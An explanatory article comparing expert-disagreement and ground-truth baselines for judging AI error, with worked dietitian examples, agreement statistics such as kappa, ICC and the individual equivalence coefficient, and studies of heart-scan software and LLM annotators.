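# Human inter-rater disagreement as the yardstick for tolerable AI error

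## Two ways to judge an AI's errors

People who build or buy AI systems for expert work, such as reading scans, estimating what is in a meal or deciding which posts break a platform's rules, have to decide how much error to accept. Some compare the AI with human experts, who often disagree about the same case, and consider it good enough if it differs from them by no more than they differ from each other. Others compare it with the correct answer, regardless of what the experts say. The same AI can meet one standard and fail the other, as an invented example about a meal shows.

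Three dietitians look at a photograph of a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate and estimate 45, 50 and 52 g. An AI estimates 48 g from the same photograph. Its estimate is within the dietitians' range but 12 g below the true amount.

| Rater | Estimate | Error against 60 g | Average distance from the (other) dietitians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian A | 45 g | −15 g | 6 g |
| Dietitian B | 50 g | −10 g | 3.5 g |
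| Dietitian C | 52 g | −8 g | 4.5 g |
| AI | 48 g | −12 g | 3 g |

The dietitians' estimates differ from each other by 4.7 g on average, and the AI's differ from theirs by only 3 g. No one in the table agrees more closely with the group than the AI does, but two of the three dietitians are closer to the actual amount on the plate.

### The basic terms

A rater is a person or system that judges a case, so the table has four raters. The ground truth is the correct answer, here 60 g, whether or not anyone can observe it. A study needs a reference standard to find or approximate the ground truth. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition being tested for, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. For a meal,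 the usual candidate is weighing the ingredients.

Engineers often use "ground truth" more loosely. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines it as the value attached to a labelled piece of data and, according to a note, this value need not match the real world. If whoever built the dataset had recorded the dietitians' average, 49 g, that would be the ground truth in this loose sense, and the AI would be off by one gram. The 49 g is better called a consensus label, which is one answer made from several raters' answers by vote, average or discussion.

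The gaps between 45, 50 and 52 g are inter-rater disagreement. If dietitian A sees the same photograph a month later and answers 51 g, the 6 g difference between A's two answers is intra-rater disagreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that analysts can usually treat one person's repeat readings as interchangeable, but different observers each have their own rating style.

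Bias is the average error of a rater or group, and repeating the judgement does not remove it. The dietitians' bias on this meal is −11 g. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, here the spread of the three estimates around their own average. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The dietitians' squared errors are 225, 100 and 64, which average 129.7. Bias squared accounts for 121 of that and noise squared for 8.7.

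The three estimates alone are enough to calculate the 8.7 but not the 121. This makes noise convenient to study, because an organisation can give the same case to several employees who do the same job and measure the spread without knowing the right answer. Kahneman said that when an insurance company did this with its underwriters, executives expected the judgements to vary by about 10 percent, but they varied by about 55 percent.

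The word "unwanted" in the definition excludes disagreement that people welcome, such as differences between film reviewers. Disagreement between doctors is unwanted because, as Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly, if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Four measures

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring whether they are too high or too low. Measured against what was actually on the plate, it is 11 g for the dietitians and 12 g for the AI. Researchers also compute it between raters, without a true value to compare against, and it then measures how much the raters disagree. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, compared AI and faculty scores for 92 medical students who had each interviewed a simulated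 patient. Their mean absolute error of 3.11 points out of 100 is the average distance between the AI's score and a teacher's, and doesn't show how far either was from the score the student deserved.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean; the formula does not use the true value. The dietitians' estimates have a standard deviation of 3.6 g around a mean of 49 g, so the coefficient is about 7%. Because it is a percentage, researchers can use it to compare the scatter of estimates for small and large meals.

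The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, needs many cases. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance from raters and error)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the cases as well as the raters. Suppose the raters' scatter has a standard deviation of 5 g. If the meals vary with a standard deviation of 20 g, the ICC is 400 ÷ 425, or 0.94. In a canteen where lunches vary by only 5 g, the same raters, with the same scatter, get 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. The formula also has several versions, which Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing side by side. A "consistency" ICC ignores a constant gap between raters and an "absolute agreement" ICC counts it, so if the consistency figure is larger, some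 raters give systematically higher ratings than others.

Kappa does a similar job for categories. Two raters who sort cases into "normal" and "abnormal" will agree on some of them by luck, and kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which obstetricians read 20 traces of unborn babies' heart rates. Two of them agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal but disagree on the other 3, so their agreement rate is 85%. One marks 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If they had sorted the traces at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%, on average. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

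The measured disagreement among experts can depend on a single expert. In the example, one of the five obstetricians calls 60% of the traces abnormal, far more than the rest, and including that person lowers the group's kappa from 0.75 to 0.45.

### The argument from expert disagreement

The expert-disagreement baseline is the rule that an AI's error is tolerable if the AI differs from experts no more than they differ from each other. In premises, the case for it runs:

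1. Qualified experts who judge the same case disagree by some amount.
2. People tolerate that amount in practice.
3. An AI that differs from the experts by no more than that amount could replace one of them without making matters worse.
4. So the AI's errors are tolerable.

Premise 1 can be checked by measurement. Premise 2 relies on ordinary behaviour. A patient who gets an estimate of 45 g from one dietitian acts on it, and the clinic does not ask two more whether they would have said 52. Premise 3 claims what statisticians call interchangeability, meaning that swapping one rater for another adds no more disagreement than experts already show. Statisticians have formal tests for this. The invented meal gives some idea of why the premise is appealing, since a patient assigned one of the three dietitians at random can expect an error of 11 g, and the AI's error is 12 g.

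Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if what people tolerate now is an acceptable standard for the future, an assumption that usually goes unstated. Someone could accept that the AI is no worse than the dietitians and still think the dietitians are not good enough.

Researchers often reason this way but seldom follow the reasoning to its conclusion. Gao and colleagues write that readers should interpret agreement between AI and humans in the context of variability among humans, since even trained examiners are only moderately consistent. In their data, differences in how strict the teachers were accounted for 37% of the variation in faculty scores that the AI's score and the choice of case left unexplained. Only one teacher scored each student, so the study did not directly measure how much two teachers would differ over the same interview. Gao and colleagues concluded that the AI's scores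 were fit for practice and feedback but not for high-stakes decisions about individual students.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of image generators, relies on an AI judge to score pictures. Four people labelled 168 of the pictures and agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35. The judge reached 0.73 against their majority verdict, higher than any two of the people reached with each other, and the authors concluded that the judge was not the weak link. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one person's. The judge also found a clear gain from one way of prompting the generators over another, but two human annotators working on fresh prompts found almost none, and the authors withdrew the claim.

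### The argument from the truth

The ground-truth baseline is the rule that an AI's error should be judged by its distance from the correct answer. The argument behind it is mostly an argument against using agreement as a substitute:

1. What hurts the person affected is an answer's distance from the truth.
2. Experts can share an error, so they can be close to each other and all far from the truth.
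3. An AI can therefore be as close to the experts as they are to each other and still be far from the truth.
4. So agreement with experts cannot show that an AI's error is tolerable.

Someone with diabetes who eats the invented meal and takes insulin for 48 g of carbohydrate has taken too little, because the meal contains 60 g. It doesn't help that person that a dietitian would probably have given a similar estimate. But the argument does not establish how many grams of error would be too many. Its defenders need a further rule for that, and the obvious candidate is a consequence-based limit, a tolerance set by the harm that an error of a given size or type does.

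Both sides can accept every figure in the table. They disagree about whether "no worse than the experts we already rely on" is a reason to tolerate an error or only a description of how things are now.

The main difficulty with the ground-truth baseline is that the truth is often unavailable. A researcher can weigh a meal before someone eats it, but few cases allow such a direct measurement. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, note that ground truth data usually relies on humans, so an evaluator who wants the truth may well get a consensus label. That label depends on who is on the panel. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* examined the detection of prolonged seizure activity in recordings of the brain's electrical signals, a task on which experts often disagree. The majority verdict changed a great deal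 with the choice of reviewers. Individual reviewers' sensitivity, the share of the majority's positive cases that they also caught, ranged from 12.5% to 100%, while the AI's ranged from 66.7% to 100%.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a partial way around this problem. It proves that, under one assumption, the rate at which an AI matches a panel's answers is a lower bound on how often the AI is right, even if nobody knows the true answers. An AI that matches the panel on 80% of cases would then be right on at least 80%. The assumption is that where the panel is wrong, the AI is more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the panel's mistake. Anyone who takes premise 2 seriously will want a reason to accept that assumption.

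### Where "human-level performance" came from

Researchers were measuring programs against human agreement before the present generation of AI. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) studied programs that decide which meaning of a word a text intends, such as whether "crane" means a bird or a machine. These programs scored about 70% on a hard word like "interest", and it was unclear whether that was good. The lower bound was the score of a program that always guesses the most common meaning, which was right about 75% of the time on average. They used agreement between human judges as the upper bound, reasoning that unreliable judges limit how well anyone can measure a program. That bound depended on the instructions given to the judges. An earlier researcher had found 68% agreement, and they found 96.8%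 with different instructions.

That was a claim about measurement, but others stated it as a limit on how accurate any machine could be. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for anyone who had established this limit and found no one, though they did find 20 systems that had scored above it.

In image recognition, researchers treated the human error rate as a score to beat. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as an error if the right category was missing from the program's top five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported a test of trained people on 1,500 of the images. The human error rate of 5.1% came from one annotator who had practised on the categories, and it was about 1.7 percentage points lower than the best program's.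 A few months later *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, to its authors' knowledge the first published result to surpass humans on that task. The paper added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the credit for surpassing humans to a later network, ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with 3.57%. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

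Claims of superhuman performance also spread to language tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that the benchmarks of the time could not show whether systems outperformed humans on these tasks.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a practical guide for engineers, recommends using human error to estimate the lowest achievable error rate and to set a "desired error rate." The human rate depends on who is measured. In the guide's hypothetical X-ray task, an untrained person errs 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who debate each image 2%. Ng uses the team's rate because it shows that the lowest achievable rate is no higher than 2%.

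Ng later grew more sceptical of the target. In a letter to readers, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Ng wrote that beating radiologists on a test set would not prove that a hospital should use the system, since administrators also care about safety, bias and rare conditions. The sequel, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, discusses labels made by people who look at the same picture as the machine. A human score of 90% on such labels means only that a second labeller disagreed with the first on one case in ten. Ng advised getting the labellers to agree on a rule, for instance that a scratch on a phone counts if it measures at least 1.5 mm, instead of trying to beat the 90%.

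## Testing whether an AI can stand in for an expert

To use expert disagreement as a baseline, an evaluator needs a test that an AI can fail. The evaluator must decide how to measure disagreement, how many cases to include, and how much more the AI may disagree with experts than they disagree with each other. Drug regulators faced much the same questions about new versions of old medicines, and several of the tests now used on AI are based on theirs.

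### From drugs to scans

When a patient switches to a new version of a drug, the amount that reaches the bloodstream may change. It also changes from one dose to the next when the patient stays on the old version. Individual bioequivalence is the idea of judging the first change by the size of the second. Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber, in *Assessing Individual Agreement*, trace it to a 1990 paper by Anderson and Hauck. The version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out in 2001 works roughly like this:

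1. Each person takes the old drug on two occasions. The analyst squares the difference between the two responses, measured on a logarithmic scale, and averages the squares over everyone.
2. Each person also takes the new drug. The analyst squares the difference between that response and a response to the old drug, and averages again.
3. The analyst subtracts the first average from the second and divides the result by half of the first.
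4. The new drug passes if the answer is no more than about 2.49.

The limit is [(ln 1.25)² + 0.05] ÷ 0.2². The first term allows the two drugs to differ by 25% on average, 0.05 allows for differences in how variable they are, and 0.2² is a benchmark for ordinary dose-to-dose variation.

In 2007 Barnhart and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to measuring instruments and human observers. One of their examples compares a manual and an electronic device for measuring the angle of the knee, each used three times on 29 people. The intraclass correlation was high, at 0.961, largely because knee angles varied so much from person to person. On the drug regulators' scale the electronic device scored about 6.1, well over the limit, because its readings differed from the manual device's much more than the manual device's repeated readings differed from one another.

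The statistician Nancy Obuchowski developed a related method for medical imaging, where researchers often want to replace a long scan with a shorter one and have no surgical or biopsy results to check either scan against. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) describes the method in two steps. Researchers first measure how well readers agree when they all use the current scan, then how well readings from the new scan agree with readings from the current one. If disagreements are about as frequent in both comparisons, and of the same types, the scans are interchangeable.

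Omoumi and Obuchowski contrast this with the shortcuts in three studies of MRI for worn spines. One study compared the total number of abnormalities found with each protocol, but totals can match even when individual patients' findings differ. Another treated the current protocol as the truth, which makes a new protocol look more accurate than it is if it repeats the same mistakes. The third reported how well the protocols agreed, with kappas as low as 0.39, but not how well readers agreed with themselves, so it couldn't show how much of the disagreement came from the protocols.

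The standard for tolerable disagreement changed somewhat between drug trials and imaging. In the drug trials, it was the difference seen when the same product was taken twice, which corresponds to intra-rater disagreement. In imaging, it became inter-rater disagreement, which is usually larger. Barnhart and colleagues once treated single readings by three observers as repeat readings by one observer. They justified this with another dataset, in which two experienced observers had differed from each other no more than each differed from themselves. Studies of AI tend to use experts' disagreement without checking whether it exceeds intra-rater disagreement.

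### The individual equivalence coefficient

Applied to an AI and a panel of experts, the drug formula becomes the individual equivalence coefficient, or IEC:

IEC = (Q_TR − Q_RR) ÷ (Q_RR ÷ 2)

Q_TR is the mean squared difference between the AI and an expert on the same case, and Q_RR is the mean squared difference between two experts. The subscripts come from the drug trials, where T was the test drug and R the reference.

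Suppose several dietitians estimate the carbohydrate in many meals. They are right on average, but each one's errors have a standard deviation of 10 g, or a variance of 100. When two raters err independently, the variances of their errors add, so Q_RR is 100 + 100 = 200 and the divisor is 100. An unbiased AI with the same noise has a Q_TR of 200, so its IEC is 0. An AI that is always right still differs from the dietitians because of their errors, so its Q_TR is 100 and its IEC is −1.

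| AI | Q_TR | IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100 | −1 |
| Unbiased, SD 5 g | 125 | −0.75 |
| Unbiased, SD 10 g | 200 | 0 |
| Always exactly 10 g too high | 200 | 0 |
| Unbiased, SD 11.2 g | 225 | 0.25 |
| Unbiased, SD 20 g | 500 | 3 |

The coefficient reflects bias, at least bias that the experts don't share, but it combines bias and random error into one score. An AI that overestimates every meal by 10 g gets the same score as one whose estimates scatter randomly around the true value by 10 g, though only the second AI's errors tend to cancel out over a week of meals.

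The score can fall below −1, even though no AI can do better than always being right. With three dietitians, an AI that reports the average of their estimates scores −1.33, because their average is closer to their answers than the truth is. An AI therefore scores better by imitating the panel than by being correct. The invented meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, for which the dietitians answered 45, 50 and 52 g, is an extreme case. The AI's answer of 48 g scores −1.26 on that meal, while the correct answer of 60 g would score about +8 because all three dietitians guessed low.

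Other measures use the same two kinds of disagreement. The Discrepancy Ratio divides one by the other instead of subtracting, so a value of 1 means parity. The evaluator can choose how to measure disagreement, and with squared differences the ratio contains the same information as the IEC.

A tolerance range is perhaps easier to explain to a clinician. If each dietitian has an SD of 10 g, 95% of the differences between two of them fall within about 28 g, and the evaluator can require 95% of the AI's differences from the dietitians to fall within the same range. Barnhart and colleagues point out that similar measures often give the share of differences between the new and old methods that falls inside some boundary, but not the share of differences between repeat measurements by the old method that does.

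### Two studies of heart scans

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound film of the heart, from which a sonographer usually takes dozens of measurements by hand. Tromp, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, tested software that takes 23 of these measurements automatically. The test used scans from 600 people, about 70% of whom had heart failure, with three human readings of each scan. The software would pass on a measurement only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its IEC was below 0.25, a non-inferiority margin set in advance.

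The software passed on all 23 measurements. Its scores ran from −0.04, for the thickness of the left ventricle's rear wall, to −0.81, for the volume of the ventricle when full. The highest upper bound for any measurement was 0.20.

If neither the software nor the experts are biased, an IEC at the margin of 0.25 means that the variance of the software's errors is 25% larger than an expert's. In the dietitians' example, the software's errors would have an SD of 11.2 g, compared with 10 g for an expert's. The mean squared difference between software and expert would be only 12.5% larger than between two experts, because both figures include an expert's own error. Tromp and colleagues describe the margin correctly in their methods, but in their results they interpret an IEC of −0.25 as meaning that the software differs from humans 25% less than humans differ from each other, when the formula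 gives 12.5%.

How impressive the result is depends a good deal on the human readings. Each human chose which video and which heartbeats to measure, while the software makes the same choice every time, and Tromp and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the humans differed more. The software could also skip poor images. On average it measured 88% of the scans that all three humans had measured, and for one measurement only 69%, so the IEC does not cover the scans it skipped. On some measurements the humans agreed poorly. For the duration of one phase of the heart's filling, their intraclass correlation was 0.34, and the software passed with about 95% of its differences from them falling within roughly 75 milliseconds either way.

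In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*, Campbell, Petrie and colleagues (2025) gave commercial software from the same line a harder task. They enrolled 867 people in Glasgow whose family doctors suspected heart failure, and excluded no one for poor image quality. Each person had one scan with a handheld device and one with a full-size machine. The software read the handheld scan, and the researchers compared its answers with two human readings of the full-size scan, using the same coefficient and 0.25 margin.

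The most important measurement was the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The software passed on this measurement, with an IEC of −0.40 and an interval from −0.60 to −0.16. On the handheld scans, it passed on only 3 of 11 measurements, and its IEC for left atrial volume was 2.23.

Even the pass on ejection fraction is weaker than it looks. The standard was loose, since the two human readings of the same scan differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. The software produced an ejection fraction for only 61% of the handheld scans. Among the patients who could be compared, it caught 61% of those whose ejection fraction was 40% or lower by the clinic's reading, and half of the patients it flagged were false alarms. Some of these errors may be in the clinic's reading, given how much the humans disagreed. Still, a doctor told that the software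 is "interchangeable" with experts would probably not expect it to miss about four in ten of these cases.

### When a small study helps the AI pass

Many imaging systems draw an outline, for instance around a tumour, and squared differences don't apply to outlines. *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, a 2025 paper by Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, adapts Obuchowski's method to this case. Her index for numerical measurements, Q_TR − Q_RR, uses squared differences. The paper replaces these with one minus the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The result is 0 if the AI's outlines overlap with the readers' as much as the readers' overlap with each other, and positive if they overlap less.

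One test compared an AI's outlines of lung nodules in 124 images with those of four radiologists. The average Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, was 0.762 between radiologists and 0.690 between the AI and the radiologists. The difference was 0.072, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.086, so the AI was not interchangeable with the panel.

*Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the method to distances between outlines. It uses the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the point where two outlines are furthest apart. A thin spike on an outline hardly changes the overlap but can greatly increase this distance. In the paper's simulations, one measure often detected a difference that the other missed.

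The weak point of Hu and colleagues' test is its null hypothesis, the assumption that a test keeps unless there is clear evidence against it. Their null hypothesis is that the AI and the readers do not differ. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a result of "no significant difference" is not enough to pass the AI. A test with a preset non-inferiority margin starts from the assumption that the AI is worse than the readers by at least that margin, and the AI passes only if the data rule that out.

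The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same AI. Suppose its true gap is 0.02, individual images vary about as much as in the lung study, and the evaluator has chosen a margin of 0.03. If both studies happen to estimate the gap correctly, the results are:

| Study | Gap and 95% interval | Pass if no difference is detected | Pass if the interval is below 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 images | 0.02 (−0.008 to 0.048) | Pass | Fail |
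| 300 images | 0.02 (0.011 to 0.029) | Fail | Pass |

A developer who wants to pass has a reason to collect few images under the first rule and many under the second.

On the handheld heart scans, the software's IEC for the width of the right ventricle was 0.00, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.35. Since the interval includes 0, a test for a difference would have found none. But the software failed by Campbell and colleagues' margin, because the data could not exclude an IEC above 0.25. Two other measurements failed in the same way, with intervals that included 0 but extended past the margin.

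Hu and colleagues state that an interval covering zero does not show that the AI and the panel are the same, and say they chose their null hypothesis for simplicity. In their simulations, the test missed fewer real differences as the number of images or readers grew, and more when the readers were inconsistent. It missed about 1% when the simulated readers' outlines stayed in place and 13% when the outlines could shift by up to three pixels. Omoumi and Obuchowski recommend fixing the largest allowable difference before the study and making the study large enough to detect it.

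### Replacing people who label data

Researchers increasingly ask large language models (LLMs) to do work that they used to give to human annotators, such as grading summaries or marking offensive posts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for deciding when this is justified. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

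1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. On each item, check how well the LLM's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well Anna's does. Whoever matches them better gets a point, and in a tie both do.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's share of points is higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the LLM has beaten Anna.
4. Do the same for every other annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
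5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators whom the LLM has beaten. The LLM passes if this is at least 0.5.

The allowance exists because an LLM is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the LLM gets a point on 80 of 100 items and Anna gets one on 88, so she is 8 percentage points better. An allowance of 0.2 adds 20 points to the LLM's score and puts it 12 points ahead. That lead is statistically significant (p is about 0.02 before the correction), so the LLM counts as having beaten her. With an allowance of 0.1, it leads by only 2 points, which is not statistically significant and doesn't count as a win.

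The choice of ε, the allowance made for the LLM, can decide whether it passes. Calderon and colleagues found that the LLMs they examined passed on almost every dataset with values above 0.3 and failed on almost every one with values below 0.05. The largest ε applies when the LLM would replace an expert, which is a little odd. The reasoning is that experts cost the most and their labels are reliable enough to support a meaningful comparison. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller ε when the annotators agree poorly, and they warn that an LLM can pass because it was compared with weak annotators.

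The test can also reward an LLM for giving the usual answer. In a dataset of graded summaries, human annotators gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, one of the weaker models in the study, gave it about as often and passed the test on that aspect. Yet across the whole dataset, its scores correlated only 0.12 with the humans'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer scores in such cases. They also prove that an LLM does best on their measure by always giving the annotators' majority vote or, for numerical scores, their average, so the measure rewards imitation, as the IEC does.

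Because the test leaves out one annotator at a time, it needs the same people to label many of the same items. Large projects often don't meet this requirement, since a crowd worker may label five items and leave, and some datasets don't record who labelled what. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that only needs several human labels per item, whoever they came from. Of the 20 datasets collected for the paper, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

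The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label and compares the mixed panel's agreement with the all-human panel's. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The evaluator repeats this several hundred times and checks whether the mixed panel's agreement stays within a margin of the human panel's in at least 95% of the samples.

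The margin is 10% of the gap between the human panel's agreement and perfect agreement. If the humans' alpha is 0.9, the mixed panel's alpha may drop to 0.89. If the humans' alpha is 0.2, the mixed panel's may drop to 0.12, a 40% loss of agreement. The test is therefore too lenient when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

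One study tested whether 18 LLMs could replace a person on a panel of raters. With their default prompts, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each model, the pass rate was 47%. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about persuasive writing. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the LLM replaced a person. The Statistical Turing Test, an earlier method, can reject an LLM for raising agreement too much because it requires the mixed and human panels to be equivalent in both directions.

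One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, came with correct labels, so the test results could be checked against them. The average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the AltRA-Test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can track accuracy on a task where people are nearly always right. Omar and colleagues note that the test cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the annotators.

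### How one careless reader moves the bar

In all of these tests, the standard depends on who is on the panel. Suppose a careless fourth dietitian, with an SD of 30 g, joins the three who each have an SD of 10 g. The average variance among the dietitians rises from 100 to (100 + 100 + 100 + 900) ÷ 4, which is 300. Q_RR is twice that, or 600. An unbiased AI now scores 0 with a variance of 300, an SD of about 17 g, whereas with the original three dietitians it needed an SD of 10 g.

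The score of an AI with an SD of 10 g would improve from 0 to −0.67 without any change in its answers. The tolerance range also widens, from about ±28 g to about ±52 g.

The fourth dietitian can also have this effect by being consistently biased. If this person's noise is the usual 10 g but their estimates average 30 g too high, the AI can have an SD of 18 g and still score 0. A similar gap between the two human readings may have made the software look better in the Glasgow study.

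The result also depends on whose disagreement sets the standard. Barnhart and colleagues compared two kinds of MRI scan with the standard X-ray method for measuring how far an artery in the neck has narrowed. Readers of the X-ray images were much more consistent, with a variance of about 140 for the left artery, compared with more than 500 for either kind of MRI. Both MRI methods failed when the X-ray method alone set the standard, but passed when all three methods set it, because the standard then included the MRI methods' own inconsistency.

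In a large pool of annotators, the majority's labels can hide an LLM's failure within a smaller group. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which people from 13 demographic groups had judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Four LLMs passed when the test used everyone's labels. When they had to pass within each group, only one did, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Choosing experts who agree closely can help an evaluator avoid careless readers, but it can also produce a panel that agrees more closely than experts in general do. Hu and colleagues consider it inappropriate to pick readers who are sure to draw nearly identical outlines, for instance because they all trained at one institution. For extremely consistent references, Barnhart and colleagues offer a version of the IEC that replaces the reference's measured variance with a fixed one, the largest that people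 would tolerate. They define it only for references whose variance is below this limit, but an evaluator could also use the limit as a ceiling for panels whose variance is higher.

An easier precaution is to repeat the analysis with each reader left out in turn. With all four dietitians on the panel, an AI with an SD of 17.3 g scores 0 and seems as good as an expert. It scores 2 when the careless dietitian is left out, and no longer seems as good as an expert.

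## What agreement among experts says about accuracy

None of the interchangeability tests uses the correct answer, so what a pass implies about accuracy depends on which kinds of error experts share and which kinds make them disagree.

### Errors that experts share

An estimate's distance from the truth has two parts: its distance from the raters' average, and that average's distance from the truth. If the dietitians' average is 15 g too low and one of them answers 4 g above the average, that person's error is 4 − 15, or −11 g. Squaring such a sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. Over the whole group the cross terms cancel, because distances from an average always add up to zero. That leaves the identity Kahneman quoted:

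mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Subtracting one dietitian's estimate from another's cancels out the true value and any bias the two share, however large. If they err independently around the same bias, their mean squared difference is 2 × noise². If their biases differ, it is larger.

Suppose every dietitian reads meals 15 g low on average, with an SD of 5 g around that. The mean squared difference between two of them is 25 + 25 = 50. Here is how five AIs would score on the IEC, which compares their disagreement with the dietitians to the dietitians' disagreement with each other:

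| AI | Root mean squared error | Mean squared difference from a dietitian | IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias and noise as the dietitians | 15.8 g | 50 | 0 |
| Always 20 g too low | 20 g | 50 | 0 |
| Always 10 g too low | 10 g | 50 | 0 |
| Always 5 g too low | 5 g | 125 | 3 |
| Always correct | 0 g | 250 | 8 |

Under the 0.25 margin from the heart-scan studies, an AI can pass only if its average is within 5.6 g of the dietitians' average. Because the dietitians' average is 15 g too low, every AI that passes reads at least 9.4 g too low on average. The perfect AI therefore fails badly, while the one that always reads 20 g too low passes. If a developer cut an AI's error from 10 g too low to 5 g too low, it would go from passing to failing.

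The expert-disagreement baseline partly works here, since a patient who moves from a dietitian to the AI in the top row is no worse off than before. But neither a pass nor a fail is evidence of whether an AI's estimates are accurate, and the perfect AI fails. An IEC of 8 shows only that the AI's estimates differ greatly from the dietitians', and someone would have to weigh a meal to find out which are more accurate.

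A shared error can vary in size from case to case. If a sauce contains sugar that isn't visible in photographs, all the dietitians will miss it, and they may agree about that meal as closely as they do about a bowl of plain rice.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Noise in the experts' answers creates a different problem by making a good AI look worse than it is. Suppose two experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right on 90% of cases, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A model that is always right agrees with each expert on 90% of cases, so it would appear to have a 10% error rate if either expert's answers were taken as the truth. Its agreement with each expert is still eight percentage points higher than the experts' agreement with each other.

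Many researchers have nevertheless treated human agreement as the highest score a machine can reach. In an early example, *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky had seven graduate students mark the noun phrases in sentences. The students scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 against a reference annotation, which Ngai and Yarowsky took as "an upper bound" for any system trained on their data. In *Automating quality control in cardiac magnetic resonance*, Cheung, Vimalesvaran and colleagues (2024) wrote that variability between readers "may serve as an upper limit" on an AI's score against a consensus of experts. Their AI judged the quality of heart scans and scored 0.91 against a four-person consensus, while the expert who had graded the training images scored 0.93. That expert was one of the four, so the 0.93 partly measures the expert's agreement with their own vote.

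Boguslav and Cohen published their 20 counterexamples in 2017, but few people noticed. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, counted seven citations of that work by March 2022 and found the ceiling claim still being made in journals and university lectures. The belief can be expensive. One group collected new word-similarity ratings partly because machines had reached the supposed ceiling on the old ones.

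Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. In the simplest version, two annotators label cases positive or negative, and both use the same formula for the probability of a positive label. They label 1,000 training cases between them, then each labels the same 100 test cases. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of positive cases a rater finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. A model trained on the 1,000 labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who averaged 0.58 against each other.

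A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it is more consistent. On a case that each annotator would call positive 70% of the time, two annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model that always answers "positive" agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

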